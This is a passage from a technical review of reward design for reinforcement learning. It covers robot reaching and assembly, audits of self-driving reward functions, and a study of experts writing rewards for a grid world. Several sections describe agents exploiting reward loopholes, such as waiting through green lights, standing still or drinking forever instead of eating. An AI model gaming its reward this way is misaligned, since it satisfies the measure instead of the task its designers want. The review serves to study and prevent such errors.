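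On two real arms, a UR5 and a Franka, the minimum-time policies were only marginally faster than policies trained with a guiding reward, though they again held the target longer. The guiding reward here came from a camera image:

r = (c / hw) × (sum of W over the target's pixels)

The image is h pixels high and w wide, c is a scaling constant, and the weight W falls from 1 at the centre of the image to 0 at the edges. The reward is therefore higher when the target looks larger and more central. Guiding episodes on the real arms lasted 150 steps, or six seconds, so an arm that arrived early spent much less time waiting at the target than in the simulation. The practice explanation would predict the smaller gap, but this is weak support because the agents also worked from camera images and a different guiding reward.

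### Counting accidental successes

With a reward of −1 per step, the agent gets no information about where the target is until it reaches it by accident. Vasan and colleagues therefore had an untrained policy choose actions at random from a normal distribution for 20,000 steps, and counted how often it reached the target. In simulation, this count, called the goal-hit rate, was closely related to how well the agent later learned, both on Reacher and on a task in which a cup has to catch a ball.

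They took 10 hits in 20,000 steps as enough for learning. At that rate, one step in 2,000 reaches the goal. SAC trained on random batches of 256 steps from its memory, so about one batch in eight would include a successful step. The full memory of 100,000 steps would hold about 50 successful steps.

The time limit changes the hit rate. A short limit may cut off attempts that would have succeeded, while a long one can leave the agent stuck somewhere uninformative. On the Franka arm, the untrained policy averaged 12.6 hits with a limit of 3 seconds, 13.0 with 6 seconds and 7.8 with 30 seconds.

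In the two-corridor maze, raising the time limit changed which behaviour was best. In the reaching task, the target stays in place until the arm reaches it, and time spent on failed attempts still counts. Vasan and colleagues therefore argue that the designer can tune the time limit without changing the task. The reset penalty matters because without it, an agent in a bad position might do better to wait for a reset.

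They then trained four robots from camera images, with five runs on each. The hours exclude resets and battery charging.

| Robot | What counts as reaching the goal | Time limit | Hits in 20,000 steps | Training steps | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Franka arm | A bean bag fills more than 12% of the image | 3, 6 or 30 s tested | 12.6, 13.0 or 7.8 | 60,000 | 1.11 |
| UR5 arm | A red blob on a screen fills more than 1.5% of the image | 6 s | 14.4 | 100,000 | 1.11 |
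| Create, a wheeled robot | A green sticky note fills at least 20% of the image | 15 s | 18.8 | 100,000 | 1.25 |
| Vector, a small wheeled robot | Its charger's symbol is central and fills about 25% of the image | 30 s | 11 | 160,000 | 4.44 |

The agents learned all four tasks. Vasan and colleagues put the training time at two to three hours, but the Vector robot needed well over four. The training time given for the Franka also looks wrong, since 60,000 steps at 25 per second take 0.67 hours.

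Measuring the hit rate took between 13 and 33 minutes per robot, which is quick for an early warning. But every robot passed the threshold with at least one time limit, so these runs could not show whether a task below the threshold would have failed. The threshold also depends on the batch size and memory size, so designers using other settings would have to work out their own threshold.

These tasks were easy to complete by accident. On the UR5 arm, random movement produced 14.4 hits in 20,000 steps. That is enough steps for about 133 full-length attempts, so roughly one attempt in ten succeeded. If a task required ten particular moves in a row, with four choices for each, random movement would produce about 0.002 hits in the same number of steps.

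A designer can raise the hit rate by making success easier at first. Vasan and colleagues did this in one demonstration on each arm, starting with a loose definition of reaching the target and tightening it over 200,000 steps.

Designers can also begin with shaping and remove it later. Lange, Hafner and Riedmiller (2025), in *NFQ2.0*, trained a real cart to swing up a hanging pole and balance it, a task that random movement might never complete. By default, they use a shaped cost with a distance term because it guides exploration and speeds up learning. They also describe how to switch during training to a cost for elapsed time, which they say designers usually prefer. After the switch, the distance term no longer affects which policy is best, but the agent may still be stuck near the behaviour it learned first.

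### Demonstrations and corrections in place of shaping

Assembly tasks would fail the goal-hit test because a robot moving at random will hardly ever plug in a memory card. Several recent systems still train on a success signal, but they get their early successes by means other than random movement.

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, present a system called HIL-SERL. They decided against reward shaping because it is specific to each task, takes a long time to design and is infeasible for some complex tasks. Their reward comes from a classifier that takes camera images and outputs 1 when the task is complete and 0 otherwise. An operator can collect its training examples in about five minutes. The only other reward term is a small penalty for gripper actions in tasks that involve grasping.

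Demonstrations and corrections from a human operator replace the shaping. The operator first demonstrates the task 20 to 30 times, then watches the robot practise and takes over when it gets stuck or goes off course. The learning algorithm draws half of every batch from the demonstrations and corrections, so it has successes to learn from at the first update. With batches of 256 and demonstrations 100 steps long, a batch would contain 1.28 successful steps on average, ten times as many as at the threshold of 10 hits.

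HIL-SERL succeeded in all 100 trials of each of the 12 tasks on which Luo and colleagues trained robots. Training took 1 to 2.5 hours for 11 of the tasks and 6 hours for fitting a timing belt. Robots trained with HIL-SERL finished in 5.4 seconds on average, while robots that only imitated people took 9.6 seconds. Discounting encourages this speed, as it does with Reacher's contact reward.

Luo and colleagues tested three tasks with the success signal alone, without demonstrations or corrections, and the success rate was 0% on all of them. With 200 demonstrations but no corrections, it was 100% for flipping an object in a pan, 48% for inserting a memory card and 0% for assembling a car dashboard.

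Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, automated the corrections. Their system, AutoSERL, starts from a single demonstration and works as follows:

1. A window slides along the demonstrated route as the attempt proceeds. If the gripper is more than 2 cm from the nearest point in the window, and that point lies ahead, the system moves the gripper there.
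2. If the robot gets stuck near the object, the system moves it back to a safe point and replays part of the demonstration.
3. Once the robot succeeds with fewer than ten interventions in an attempt, the system stops intervening for good.

In AutoSERL, a person labels each success, and the robot receives no other reward. After 8 to 45 minutes of training, the robot succeeded in all 50 trials of each of six tasks, including plugging in a USB connector and opening a drawer. SERL, the method AutoSERL builds on, had 20 demonstrations and the same training time but no interventions, and it failed every trial on four of the six tasks. Objects started in the same place in every trial.

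The third step shows that guidance outside the reward can also over-constrain exploration. When the system kept intervening throughout training on the drawer task, performance peaked after about 19,500 steps and then fell. On another task, intervening at smaller deviations from the route led to too many interventions and slowed learning. But because the guidance isn't part of the reward, the robot loses no reward by leaving the demonstrated route once the interventions stop. On the plug task, the trained policy took 54 steps, compared with 99 in the demonstration. A reward for staying near the route would have continued to penalise such shortcuts.

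### Starting from a trained policy

A robot can also begin with a policy that already succeeds some of the time. In *RL-100*, Lei, Li and colleagues (2025) first trained robots to imitate people on eight tasks, such as folding towels and unscrewing a nut. The better of two imitation methods succeeded in 67.8% of trials on average. Reinforcement learning from stored batches of the robots' own attempts raised the average to 91.8%, and further reinforcement learning while they practised raised it to 100%. Counting two versions of the final policy, the robots succeeded in all 1,000 trials. Each task took an average of 1.8 hours of demonstrations and about 12 hours of the robot's own attempts.

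For seven of the tasks, the reward was 1 for success, with a small penalty for each step and another for jerky movement. The eighth task, pushing a T-shaped block into position, used a dense reward. It penalised the block's distance from the correct position and orientation, and gave −1 whenever the block moved too little in a step. The robot was therefore also penalised for moving round the block to push from another side, even when that was the right thing to do. This penalty did not prevent the robot from learning the task, since it succeeded in every final trial, but Lei and colleagues report no version without it.

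*π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2026) used a minimum-time reward on much longer tasks: making espresso, folding laundry and assembling cardboard boxes, each lasting 5 to 15 minutes. The robots started from a general-purpose policy trained on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations. The reward was −1 at each step, 0 on success and a large penalty on failure. The penalty is necessary because attempts can end in failure. Without it, failing after 50 steps would score −50 and succeeding after 200 would score −200, so the robot would do best to fail quickly. Reacher avoids this problem by keeping the same target until the arm reaches it.

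A separate network learns to predict the return, which for a successful attempt is minus the number of steps remaining. The system compares predictions before and after each stretch of movement to judge whether the robot gained or lost time. The policy learns from both good and bad actions, labeled as such, and then runs with the label set to "good". The robot therefore gets feedback throughout the task, and no designer has to specify what progress looks like because the system learns from experience how long the task takes.

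Success rates exceeded 90% on every task except folding a wide variety of laundry. On that task and on making espresso, successful completions per hour were more than double those from fine-tuning on demonstrations alone. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that their exploration is simple and relies on randomness in the policy and on human corrections. The robot would not discover a better way to do a task if neither of these produced it.

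*RL Token* (Xu, Springenberg and colleagues, 2026) restricts exploration more directly. A small network adjusts the actions that a pretrained policy proposes, with a penalty proportional to the squared size of each adjustment. The only reward is a person's judgement of success or failure at the end of each attempt. The method used 15 minutes to 5 hours of robot data per task, on top of 1 to 10 hours of demonstrations, and raised the success rate on a difficult screw-driving task from 20% to 65%. Removing the penalty hurt performance more than removing any of the three other parts tested. Even with the penalty, the robot learned to press and wiggle an Ethernet plug that failed to go in, which nobody had done in the demonstrations.

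HIL-SERL failed to learn the same Ethernet task. The task takes hundreds of steps, and HIL-SERL chooses one action at a time, so value has to spread back from the final reward through every step. The method in *RL Token* chooses ten actions at a time, so value spreads back through a tenth as many decisions. *Res-HIL* (2026) likewise reports that HIL-SERL solved three insertion tasks but failed on two cable-handling tasks.

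Learned progress rewards can save time even where a success signal is enough. In *Event2Reward* (2026), a real robot reached the required performance in 15 minutes with a learned reward and in about 45 with the success signal alone, though each was run only once. Even a pretrained policy sometimes needs denser feedback, as Tsao and colleagues showed with a WidowX arm.

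## Published reward functions for self-driving cars

Driving, unlike plugging in a cable, has no agreed task metric, because a good drive is quick, safe, legal and comfortable, and people weigh these differently. Researchers who train driving agents therefore tend to write one reward function that both defines the task and guides the agent. Knox, Allievi and colleagues checked such functions for errors in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, posted in 2021 and published in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* in 2023.

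"Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving" reviews 19 papers, comprising all those found in a search of leading robotics and machine-learning venues and some from respected venues that specialise in driving. It examines ten of them, chosen arbitrarily, in more detail to establish, where possible, each one's reward, discount factor, time step and conditions for ending an episode. The teams that wrote these ten papers filled in gaps by correspondence, and eight teams also explained how they had designed their reward. Half of the ten papers used CARLA, an open-source driving simulator.

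The audit has eight checks. A reward that fails any of the first four has a fault, while the other four only give warnings.

### Rewards for a style of driving

The first check is for unsafe shaping. A reward function fails if it contains shaping terms and its designers neither used a method known to be safe, such as potential-based shaping, nor argued persuasively that the terms were harmless. The check is based on the principle "specify how to measure outcomes, not how to achieve them".

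Of the 19 papers, 13 clearly used shaping, two arguably did and four did not. The table lists some of the behaviours they rewarded, directly or by penalising the opposite. The conflict over changing lanes comes from the audit, and the other conflicts are illustrations.

| Rewarded behaviour | When it conflicts with good driving |
|---|---|
| Staying near the centre of the lane | A cyclist is riding at the edge of the lane |
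| Not changing lanes | Someone nearby is driving or walking unpredictably |
| Staying out of the opposite lane | A parked van blocks the way |
| Steering straight | The road bends |
| Overtaking | The car ahead is already going at a safe speed |
| Keeping away from other vehicles | The car has to merge into heavy traffic |
| Keeping the turn signal off | The car is about to turn |

A penalty for fuel use can also discourage a useful manoeuvre. But fuel is a real cost, so with the right weight the agent burns extra fuel only when it gains something worth more. Lane position has no such weight, because it matters only as a means to other things.

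The harm a reward term does depends on its size and form. The steering penalty comes from a roundabout task, where the car has to steer. But a steering angle of 0.3 radians (17°) lowers the reward by only 0.045 per step, while driving at the ideal speed adds 5, so the penalty can hardly deter a necessary turn.

The penalties for entering the opposite lane differ much more. Suppose passing a parked van takes three seconds, or 30 steps, on the wrong side of the road. The reward function in the 2017 paper that introduced CARLA penalises the change in the car's overlap with the opposite lane, so the car loses 2 when it crosses over and gets 2 back when it returns. This is close to potential-based shaping. At γ = 0.99, the manoeuvre lowers the discounted return by about 0.5, which is about the reward for half a metre of progress.

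Liang and colleagues (2018) instead subtracted 100 at every step of overlap, or 3,000 in total for passing the van. They also added the car's speed in km/h to the reward at each step, which equals 36 per metre travelled. Without discounting, passing the van increases the total reward only if at least 83 metres of the route remain. At γ = 0.9, the discount they used in training, passing at 60 km/h scores about −360 even if the road beyond the van is endless. Waiting behind the van scores 0, so the car gets a higher score by never passing.

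Jaritz and colleagues (2018) trained an agent for a racing game with a shaped reward that multiplied the car's speed by a factor that fell with distance from the middle of the track. If a racing line lowers that factor from 1 to 0.8, the car has to go 25% faster to earn the same reward per step. The team observed that its cars did not take the best lines, partly because they always tried to stay in the centre.

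Eight of the ten papers chosen for closer study used shaping. None of the eight stated its true reward separately or discussed whether its shaping was safe. Most compared their trained agents by measures other than return, so readers can't easily tell whether frequent collisions came from poor learning or from the reward.

### Crashing compared with standing still

The second check compares the returns of two drives when people would agree which is better. One car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination, and the other stays parked. This comparison was possible for nine of the ten rewards, and seven of those nine gave the drive that crashes a higher return. Under Liang and colleagues' reward, for example, that drive scores 16,900 and staying parked scores 0. The half-kilometre before the crash adds 18,000, and the crash subtracts only 1,100, including the penalty for a second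 in the opposite lane.

The third check asks how often a car may crash before its reward favours standing still. It applies to the two rewards that passed the second check. One came from Isele and colleagues (2018), whose agent learned to cross an intersection. It received −0.01 for every step of 0.2 seconds, −10 for a collision and +1 for reaching the other side, with a limit of 20 seconds. Knox and colleagues assume a left turn of about 20 metres that takes 4 seconds. They ignore discounting, which gives these returns:

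- Arriving: 20 × (−0.01) + 1 = 0.8
- Crashing halfway: 10 × (−0.01) − 10 = −10.1
- Standing still until time runs out: 100 × (−0.01) = −1

If p is the probability of arriving safely, driving and standing still have the same expected return when

0.8p − 10.1(1 − p) = −1

This gives p = 9.1/10.9, or about 0.835, which is 5.06 successful crossings for every crash. The crash adds half a crossing, so the car travels (5.06 + 0.5) × 0.02 km, or about 0.11 km, per collision. Any agent that crashes less often than once every 110 metres gets more reward by driving than by standing still.

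The human figures come from the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Rates of Motor Vehicle Crashes, Injuries, and Deaths* (2017). US drivers aged 16 and 17 had 1,432 police-reported crashes per 100 million miles, or one every 112,000 km. Knox and colleagues divide this distance by 37, an estimate of how much drunkenness multiplies the risk, which gives about 3,000 km per crash for a drunk teenager. The crash rate per kilometre that is acceptable under the intersection reward is therefore about 27,000 times as high.

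The other reward, from a system called LeTS-Drive, breaks even at about 1 km per collision. (The audit's appendix prints the return for a crash as −515.71. The correct figure is about −2,342, which does give the published result.)

The comparison with human drivers is rough, because a turn across an intersection is riskier than an average stretch of road. But one crash in six attempts is unacceptable by any standard. Including the discount, with γ = 0.99 at each step, raises the break-even distance only to 0.14 km. The time limit matters more. Isele and colleagues allowed 60 seconds when something blocked the agent's view, which raises the total penalty for standing still from 1 to 3. If the crossing still takes 4 seconds, the break-even distance falls to about 0.05 km, so with a longer limit the agent can crash more often and still score better than by standing still.

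To match the drunk teenager, the collision penalty would have to be about 270,000 instead of 10. An agent that still crashes often would then learn not to move. Knox and colleagues acknowledge this objection but answer that designers can start from a policy that already drives fairly well, or raise the penalty gradually to its true value during training. A fixed low penalty may suit a beginner but is too low once the agent has learned to drive. Knox also warns in *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems* that some algorithms clip rewards, which can shrink a penalty of a million to the size of a reward of 1.

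### Loopholes and warning signs

In the fourth check, the designer takes a drive that shows bad behaviour the agent has learned and compares its score with that of the same drive without the bad behaviour. If the bad drive scores higher, the reward has a loophole. Knox and colleagues found no catastrophic loopholes in the published results, perhaps because the designers had already removed them by tuning the rewards.

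A reward function can have a loophole even if no agent has found it. Liang and colleagues' reward has no term for reaching the destination. Completing a 1 km route at 60 km/h earns 36,000 and ends the episode, while driving around at that speed for the full six-minute limit earns 216,000, less any penalties for steering against the route instructions. The agent that rode a bicycle in circles around its starting point had a similar incentive.

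The remaining checks are simpler:

- Missing outcomes: a reward for progress that ignores comfort allows violent acceleration. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, list nine publications that leave comfort out entirely.
- Redundant outcomes: penalties for both collisions and repair costs count the damage to the car twice.
- Trial-and-error design: all eight teams that described their process had written a weighted sum and adjusted its weights or terms until the agent drove acceptably.
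- Incomplete description: only one of the ten papers, by Liang and colleagues, fully described its reward, discount factor, time step and ending conditions.

Designing a reward function by trial and error can cause reward overfitting, which makes comparisons between algorithms unfair. Knox and colleagues still accept trial and error for shaping terms kept separate from the true reward, and when an agent's behaviour shows designers that they had misunderstood what they wanted. Knox and other researchers later tested for reward overfitting in an experiment with expert designers.

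Omitting the length of a time step can hide large differences in how quickly future rewards are discounted. At γ = 0.99, a reward loses 90% of its value in 23 seconds if each step lasts 0.1 seconds, but in nearly eight minutes if each step lasts 2 seconds. The ten papers include both step lengths, and one paper's first author did not know how long a step lasted in simulated time.

### How much the audit proves

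Knox and colleagues calculated returns but trained no agents. Under all nine reward functions they could compare, arriving safely scored higher than crashing, so an agent that can learn to drive safely is rewarded for doing so. The low collision penalties matter when a riskier action increases other parts of the reward, for example when a risky turn saves time.

People can also disagree about which reward terms are shaping and which are part of the task. One of the 19 papers rewarded keeping to the right, which some US states require by law and others do not. Abouelazm and colleagues class staying in lane as obeying traffic rules, whereas the audit counts several lane terms as shaping. Penalties for getting too close are also hard to classify. *Socially aware navigation for mobile robots* (2025) reports that every work it surveys penalises the robot for coming too close to people. People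 dislike this even when the robot never touches them, so keeping a distance is part of the robot's task, whereas between cars it is mainly a way to avoid collisions.

Even progress is hard to define. Knox and colleagues considered rewarding the share of the route completed, but this measure gives the same average score to a taxi that always stops halfway and one that cancels half its trips and completes the rest. They said they would prefer the second taxi.

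Abouelazm and colleagues accept the audit's criticisms but consider its manual checks hard to do in complex traffic. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) turns the comparison of rankings into a score from −1 to 1. Suppose a reward gives 10 for arriving, 0 for staying parked and −50 for crashing. A car that arrives nine times in ten and otherwise crashes averages 4, so the reward ranks it above staying parked. If people rank it below staying parked but otherwise agree with the reward, they agree on five of the six pairs that the four cases form, and the score is (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. Designers can use the score to compare imperfect rewards, but it depends on their choice of drives.

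### Retraining with a simpler reward

In *CaRL*, Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) ran some of the missing experiments, training agents in CARLA with the reward function from Roach, a popular driving system. Like one of the reward functions in the audit, it rewards the car for matching a desired speed, position and orientation calculated by hand-written rules.

Their own reward is based mainly on the percentage of the route completed at each step. Lesser violations, such as speeding, reduce the reward, and a serious one, such as a collision, ends the episode. The table shows the average driving score from five training runs. This score combines route completion with penalties for violations, up to a maximum of 100. The batch size is the number of steps PPO averages over in each update.

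| Reward | Batch of 256 | Batch of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| Roach | 34 | 2 |
| Route completion | 21 | 38 |

Shaping helped when batches were small, but when they were large, the Roach agents got stuck standing still on many routes, collecting the rewards for position and orientation. The Roach reward's dependence on small batches is a case of reward overfitting. Jaeger and colleagues suggest that larger batches smooth the updates, which makes it harder to escape a local optimum.

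The best scores for the two rewards, 34 and 38, are close given the variation between runs. The simpler reward's main advantage was that it allowed much larger training runs. With 300 million steps and batches of 16,384, its score reached 64.

The Roach reward also had a loophole. It gave the car a positive reward for standing still at a red light, and CARLA's lights are red for much longer than they are green. Some agents therefore learned to wait through the green light for the next red one. Many later stopped doing this, but the final policies still slowed down as they approached green lights.

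However, the simpler reward fails the audit's second check. A car that crashes halfway along its route scores 50 − 1 = 49, while one that stands still scores 0. Jaeger and colleagues kept the crash penalty small so that agents early in training would not learn to avoid driving.

A reward with no shaping can have the same fault. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) gives +1 for reaching the goal, −0.75 for colliding and −0.75 for leaving the road. The episode continues after a collision, so a car that hits another and still reaches its goal scores 0.25, more than a car that never moves.

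Shaping terms remain common in newer work. *Kinematics-Aware Latent World Models for Data-Efficient Autonomous Driving* (2026) rewards progress and speed and penalises distance from the lane centre. *SceneFactory* (2026) uses six dense reward terms, including one for lane-keeping and a penalty for driving below 1 m/s.

Sisask et al. (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, keep a reward term for driving near the centre of the road but vary its weight by a factor of up to 100 between agents. They also shift the preferred position by up to 30 cm to either side. Each agent receives its own values as inputs, so one network learns many driving styles. They do this to fill the simulated roads with varied drivers, but it also prevents any single lane position or weight from shaping all the training.

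## Thirty experts design a reward for a small grid world

In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) watched people design rewards, whereas the driving audit covered finished ones. The task was small enough for a computer to calculate the best policy under any reward and check whether that policy did what the designer wanted. More than half of the 30 participants submitted a reward that failed this check in at least some layouts of the grid.

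The participants mostly worked by trial and error. When Booth and colleagues surveyed 24 other practitioners, 92% said they had designed their most recent reward that way.

### The Hungry Thirsty task

The agent moves around a small grid with food in one corner, water in another, and walls that block some moves. An episode lasts 200 steps. On each step the agent can move in one of four directions, eat or drink, under these rules:

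- The agent is hungry unless it ate on the previous step.
- It can eat only at the food, and only when it isn't thirsty.
- It becomes thirsty with probability 0.1 on each step, and stays thirsty until it drinks at the water.

The task metric is the number of steps on which the agent isn't hungry ("fed steps"). The best policy is to drink, walk to the food, eat until thirst returns, and walk back to the water.

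Rewards in this task depend only on hunger and thirst, so a designer has to choose just four numbers, written in this order:

[hungry and thirsty, hungry only, thirsty only, neither]

The sparse reward, [0, 0, 1, 1], adds up to the task metric. A designer might also reward the agent for not being thirsty, since it has to drink before it can eat. Singh, Lewis and Barto, who introduced the task in 2009, found that [−0.05, −0.01, 1.0, 0.5] worked best in a version without episodes. With this reward, a hungry agent loses 0.05 per step if it hasn't drunk and 0.01 if it has, which guides it very gently towards the water without ever giving it a positive reward while it is hungry.

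### Ranking 5,196 rewards

Before studying people, Booth and colleagues tested how much a reward's success depends on the learning algorithm and its settings. They built rewards from nine values between −1 and 1 and dropped those that obviously favoured staying at the water, which left 5,196. They then trained ten Q-learning agents on each reward for 2,000 episodes, and repeated this with different discount factors and learning rates. They scored each reward by the total number of fed steps throughout training, which reflected both how fast the agents learned and how well they performed by the end.

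To compare two settings, they ranked the rewards by score in each and calculated Kendall's rank correlation, τ. This looks at every pair of rewards. A pair is concordant if the same reward scores higher in both settings, and discordant if the order flips. Leaving aside ties, for which Booth and colleagues used an adjusted version,

τ = (concordant pairs − discordant pairs) / all pairs

τ is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed rankings, and about 0 for unrelated rankings. At τ = 0.07, the two settings agree on 53.5% of pairs, slightly more than the 50% expected by chance.

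Booth and colleagues compared algorithms on only 107 rewards because training neural networks takes longer. Participants in the study of designers had written these rewards, each of which led to the right policy at least when food and water were close together. Booth and colleagues trained agents on each reward with Q-learning, DDQN (a version of Q-learning that uses neural networks), PPO, and A2C, which adjusts the policy directly, as PPO does.

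| Rewards | Settings compared | τ |
|---|---|---|
| 5,196 | γ = 0.99 and γ = 0.8 | 0.07 |
| 5,196 | γ = 0.99 and γ = 0.5 | 0.04 |
| 5,196 | γ = 0.8 and γ = 0.5 | 0.12 |
| 5,196 | Learning rates 0.25 and 0.05 | 0.11 |
| 107 | PPO and A2C | 0.25 |
| 107 | PPO and Q-learning | 0.13 |
| 107 | A2C and DDQN | −0.01 |
| 107 | PPO and DDQN | −0.04 |
| 107 | DDQN and Q-learning | −0.06 |
| 107 | A2C and Q-learning | −0.08 |

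PPO and A2C have the highest correlation, but they agree on only about 62% of pairs. They are closely related algorithms, so some agreement is unsurprising. They were also the only two with the same best reward, the sparse one.

The reward [−1, −1, −1, 0.1] shows how large the differences can be. Booth and colleagues retested it with 1,000 agents in each setting. Over the whole of training, the agents averaged about 47 fed steps per episode at γ = 0.8 and about 6 at γ = 0.99.

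Starting estimates probably explain the difference, though no experiment tested this. The reward is −1 on every step, plus 1.1 when the agent is neither hungry nor thirsty. In an endless task, the constant −1 doesn't change which policy is best, but it makes every true value much lower. An agent that never eats has a return of −1/(1 − γ), which is −5 at γ = 0.8 and −100 at γ = 0.99. If the Q-values start near 0, they are slightly too high at γ = 0.8 and far too high at γ = 0.99. Optimistic starting values made the agent in the two-corridor maze explore, but when the values are this far too high, an agent may spend most of its training learning that each action in each cell is worse than it estimated.

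Changing the algorithm can matter as much. With the reward [−0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1], DDQN agents collected 232,055 fed steps over 5,000 episodes and A2C agents collected 107. Booth and colleagues chose this reward because the gap was so large, so they could expect a smaller one in a retest. With 30 agents per algorithm, the retest averages were about 139,000 and 15,000, and the difference was still statistically significant.

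Chance must also account for some of the low correlations. Each score is an average over only ten agents, and when many rewards perform about equally well, small random differences can change their ranking. The retests show that how well some rewards perform does depend on the setting, but this is probably true of fewer rewards than the low τ values suggest.

Dierkes, Hoos and colleagues (2024), in *Combining Automated Optimisation of Hyperparameters and Reward Shape*, found a similar dependence in a larger task, Lunar Lander, in which a simulated spacecraft must land on a pad. They trained PPO agents with 100 values of a reward weight, each combined with 100 values of a setting such as the discount factor or learning rate. The best weight for distance changed a great deal with the setting, while the best weight for speed changed less and the best weight for tilt stayed near zero.

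They also tried tuning the reward weights and the algorithm's settings together. On a simulated humanoid that had to walk as far as possible, SAC scored 3,273 before tuning, 5,284 with only the weights tuned, 4,881 with only the settings tuned, and 6,033 with both tuned. On two easier tasks, tuning both generally brought no further gain. A designer who fixes the reward before tuning the algorithm may therefore miss the best combination, at least on harder tasks.

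### An hour at the keyboard

The study's 30 participants came from four US research universities. They were 17 PhD students, 7 advanced undergraduates, 5 master's students and a postdoctoral researcher. All had done research involving reinforcement learning or passed a course that covered it in depth.

Each expert had an hour to choose a reward, a learning algorithm and its settings, train agents and revise the choices, while thinking aloud. They had to train at least three agents, and five minutes before the end they submitted their best combination. Everyone received $40, plus another $10 if their combination ranked in the top ten when the researchers retrained it. The first 12 participants used a 6×6 grid but struggled, so Booth and colleagues gave the other 18 a 4×4 grid.

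The participants tried 4.1 different rewards on average. All but one of them (97%) used shaping, although every available algorithm could learn from the sparse reward. The bonus may have encouraged this, because it depended on cumulative performance, which favours agents that learn quickly. But shaping did not reliably speed up learning, since none of the 107 rewards in the comparison between algorithms beat the sparse one with PPO or A2C.

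Half of the participants pointed out a specific error at least once before changing their reward. One noticed that a large penalty for being hungry and thirsty also punished the agent on its way back to the water. Others chose numbers with little reasoning. One participant set three of the four values by judging how good or bad each state was, and gave the last "some arbitrary small value".

### Why participant P25's agent keeps drinking

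Most participants (83%) decided on numbers by asking how good it is to be in each state. The participant whom Booth and colleagues call P25 reasoned that being neither hungry nor thirsty is best, so it should earn 1, and that being both is worst, so it should earn −1. P25 also thought thirst was worse than hunger, and so gave 0.3 for being only hungry and −0.35 for being only thirsty. The reward was therefore

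[−1.0, 0.3, −0.35, 1.0]

The reward ranks the four states reasonably, but the agent maximises total reward over time. If it stays at the water and drinks on every step, it is always hungry and never thirsty, so it earns 0.3 per step, or 60 over an episode, without ever eating.

Now suppose that the food is nine steps from the water, the longest distance in the 4×4 grid. If the agent reaches the food before it gets thirsty, an average round trip earns:

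- 10 × 0.3 = 3 for the steps when it is only hungry, at the water and on the way to the food
- 9 × 1 = 9 for the steps when it is neither hungry nor thirsty
- −0.35 for the step when it has just eaten but has become thirsty
- 9 × (−1) = −9 for the walk back to the water, hungry and thirsty

The total is 2.65 over 29 steps, whereas drinking for 29 steps earns 8.7. Even that total requires the agent to walk nine steps without getting thirsty, which has a probability of 0.9⁹, or 39%. On the other trips, the agent has to turn back without eating and loses 1 on every step of the return. Including these, the agent averages −0.08 per step over repeated trips.

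Over a whole episode, drinking scores 60 and making trips scores about −17, even though the trips produce about 45 fed steps and drinking produces none. Booth and colleagues likewise report that the best policy under P25's reward is to drink indefinitely. The contact bonus in the block task had the same effect.

The error is to treat the four numbers as ratings of single moments. Being hungry but not thirsty is better than being both, but only because it lets the agent eat. The agent can stay in that state indefinitely, so P25's small reward of 0.3 for it added up and decided the outcome. The −0.35 for being thirsty but not hungry hardly mattered, because the agent can't stay in that state. A thirsty agent can't eat, so it is hungry again one step later.

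Only 30% of participants mentioned rewards adding up or how often the agent would visit each state. One of them, P23, warned that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty would make the agent collect rewards at the water instead of looking for food. P23's own reward function, [−0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1.0], still gave a positive reward for that state.

Booth and colleagues note that Knox and Stone had earlier found the same short-sighted habit in non-experts who trained agents by giving feedback. Knox has since asked whether the word "reward" itself misleads designers. In everyday use, a reward is a response to something good, so it's natural to give one whenever the agent is in a good state.

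If experts make this mistake, their intuitions may also be a poor guide to building systems that design rewards automatically. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) raises this doubt after finding that only 4 of the 30 design choices it tested in such systems clearly helped.

### When the food is further away

Booth and colleagues tested the submitted rewards with value iteration, which calculates a near-optimal policy without trial-and-error learning. They ran it once with each participant's reward and discount factor, and once with the sparse reward at γ = 0.99. A reward was valid for a layout if the two policies produced the same number of fed steps in 100 test episodes.

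| Grid | Valid with food and water in adjacent corners | Valid with food and water in opposite corners |
|---|---|---|
| 6×6 | 10 of 12 | 4 of 12 |
| 4×4 | 15 of 18 | 10 of 18 |
| Both | 25 of 30 (83%) | 14 of 30 (47%) |

The other 16 participants (53%) submitted a reward that failed to encode the task in at least some layouts. Because the test used each participant's own discount factor, some failures may come from a low discount rather than from the four numbers. The test is also strict, since a policy that falls slightly short of the best counts as a failure. But the rewards that Booth and colleagues describe in detail fail badly, because the agent stays at the water.

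Under P23's reward, the best policy depends on the distance to the food. Drinking forever earns 0.5 per step. By the same calculation as for P25, repeated trips to the food earn about 0.62 per step when it is three steps away, so the agent does best to go and eat. When the food is nine steps away, the trips earn only 0.39, and the agent does best to stay at the water. The longer walk means fewer meals and more trips that the agent has to abandon, while the reward for drinking stays the same.

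With P25's reward, the margin is so small that the discount factor also affects which behavior is better. When the food is three steps away, trips earn 0.32 per step and drinking earns 0.30. At γ = 0.99, trips are still slightly better, but at γ = 0.9, drinking is better.

Retraining in a harder layout makes things worse here, though it may fix a brittle policy. An agent that trains there long enough on P23's reward will learn to stay at the water, while a policy that learned to fetch food in an easy layout might still find some in the harder one.

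A participant could easily miss this problem. The positions of food and water changed at random each time someone trained a new agent, and a third of the possible arrangements put them in opposite corners. Someone who trained only three agents had a 30% chance of never seeing such a layout. When an agent did badly in one, the participant could not easily tell whether the reward was wrong or the agent needed more training.

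### What the overfitting figure measures

Booth and colleagues define a reward as overfit to a setting if it beats another reward there but does worse than that reward across a wider range of settings. A setting includes the algorithm, its parameters and the environment.

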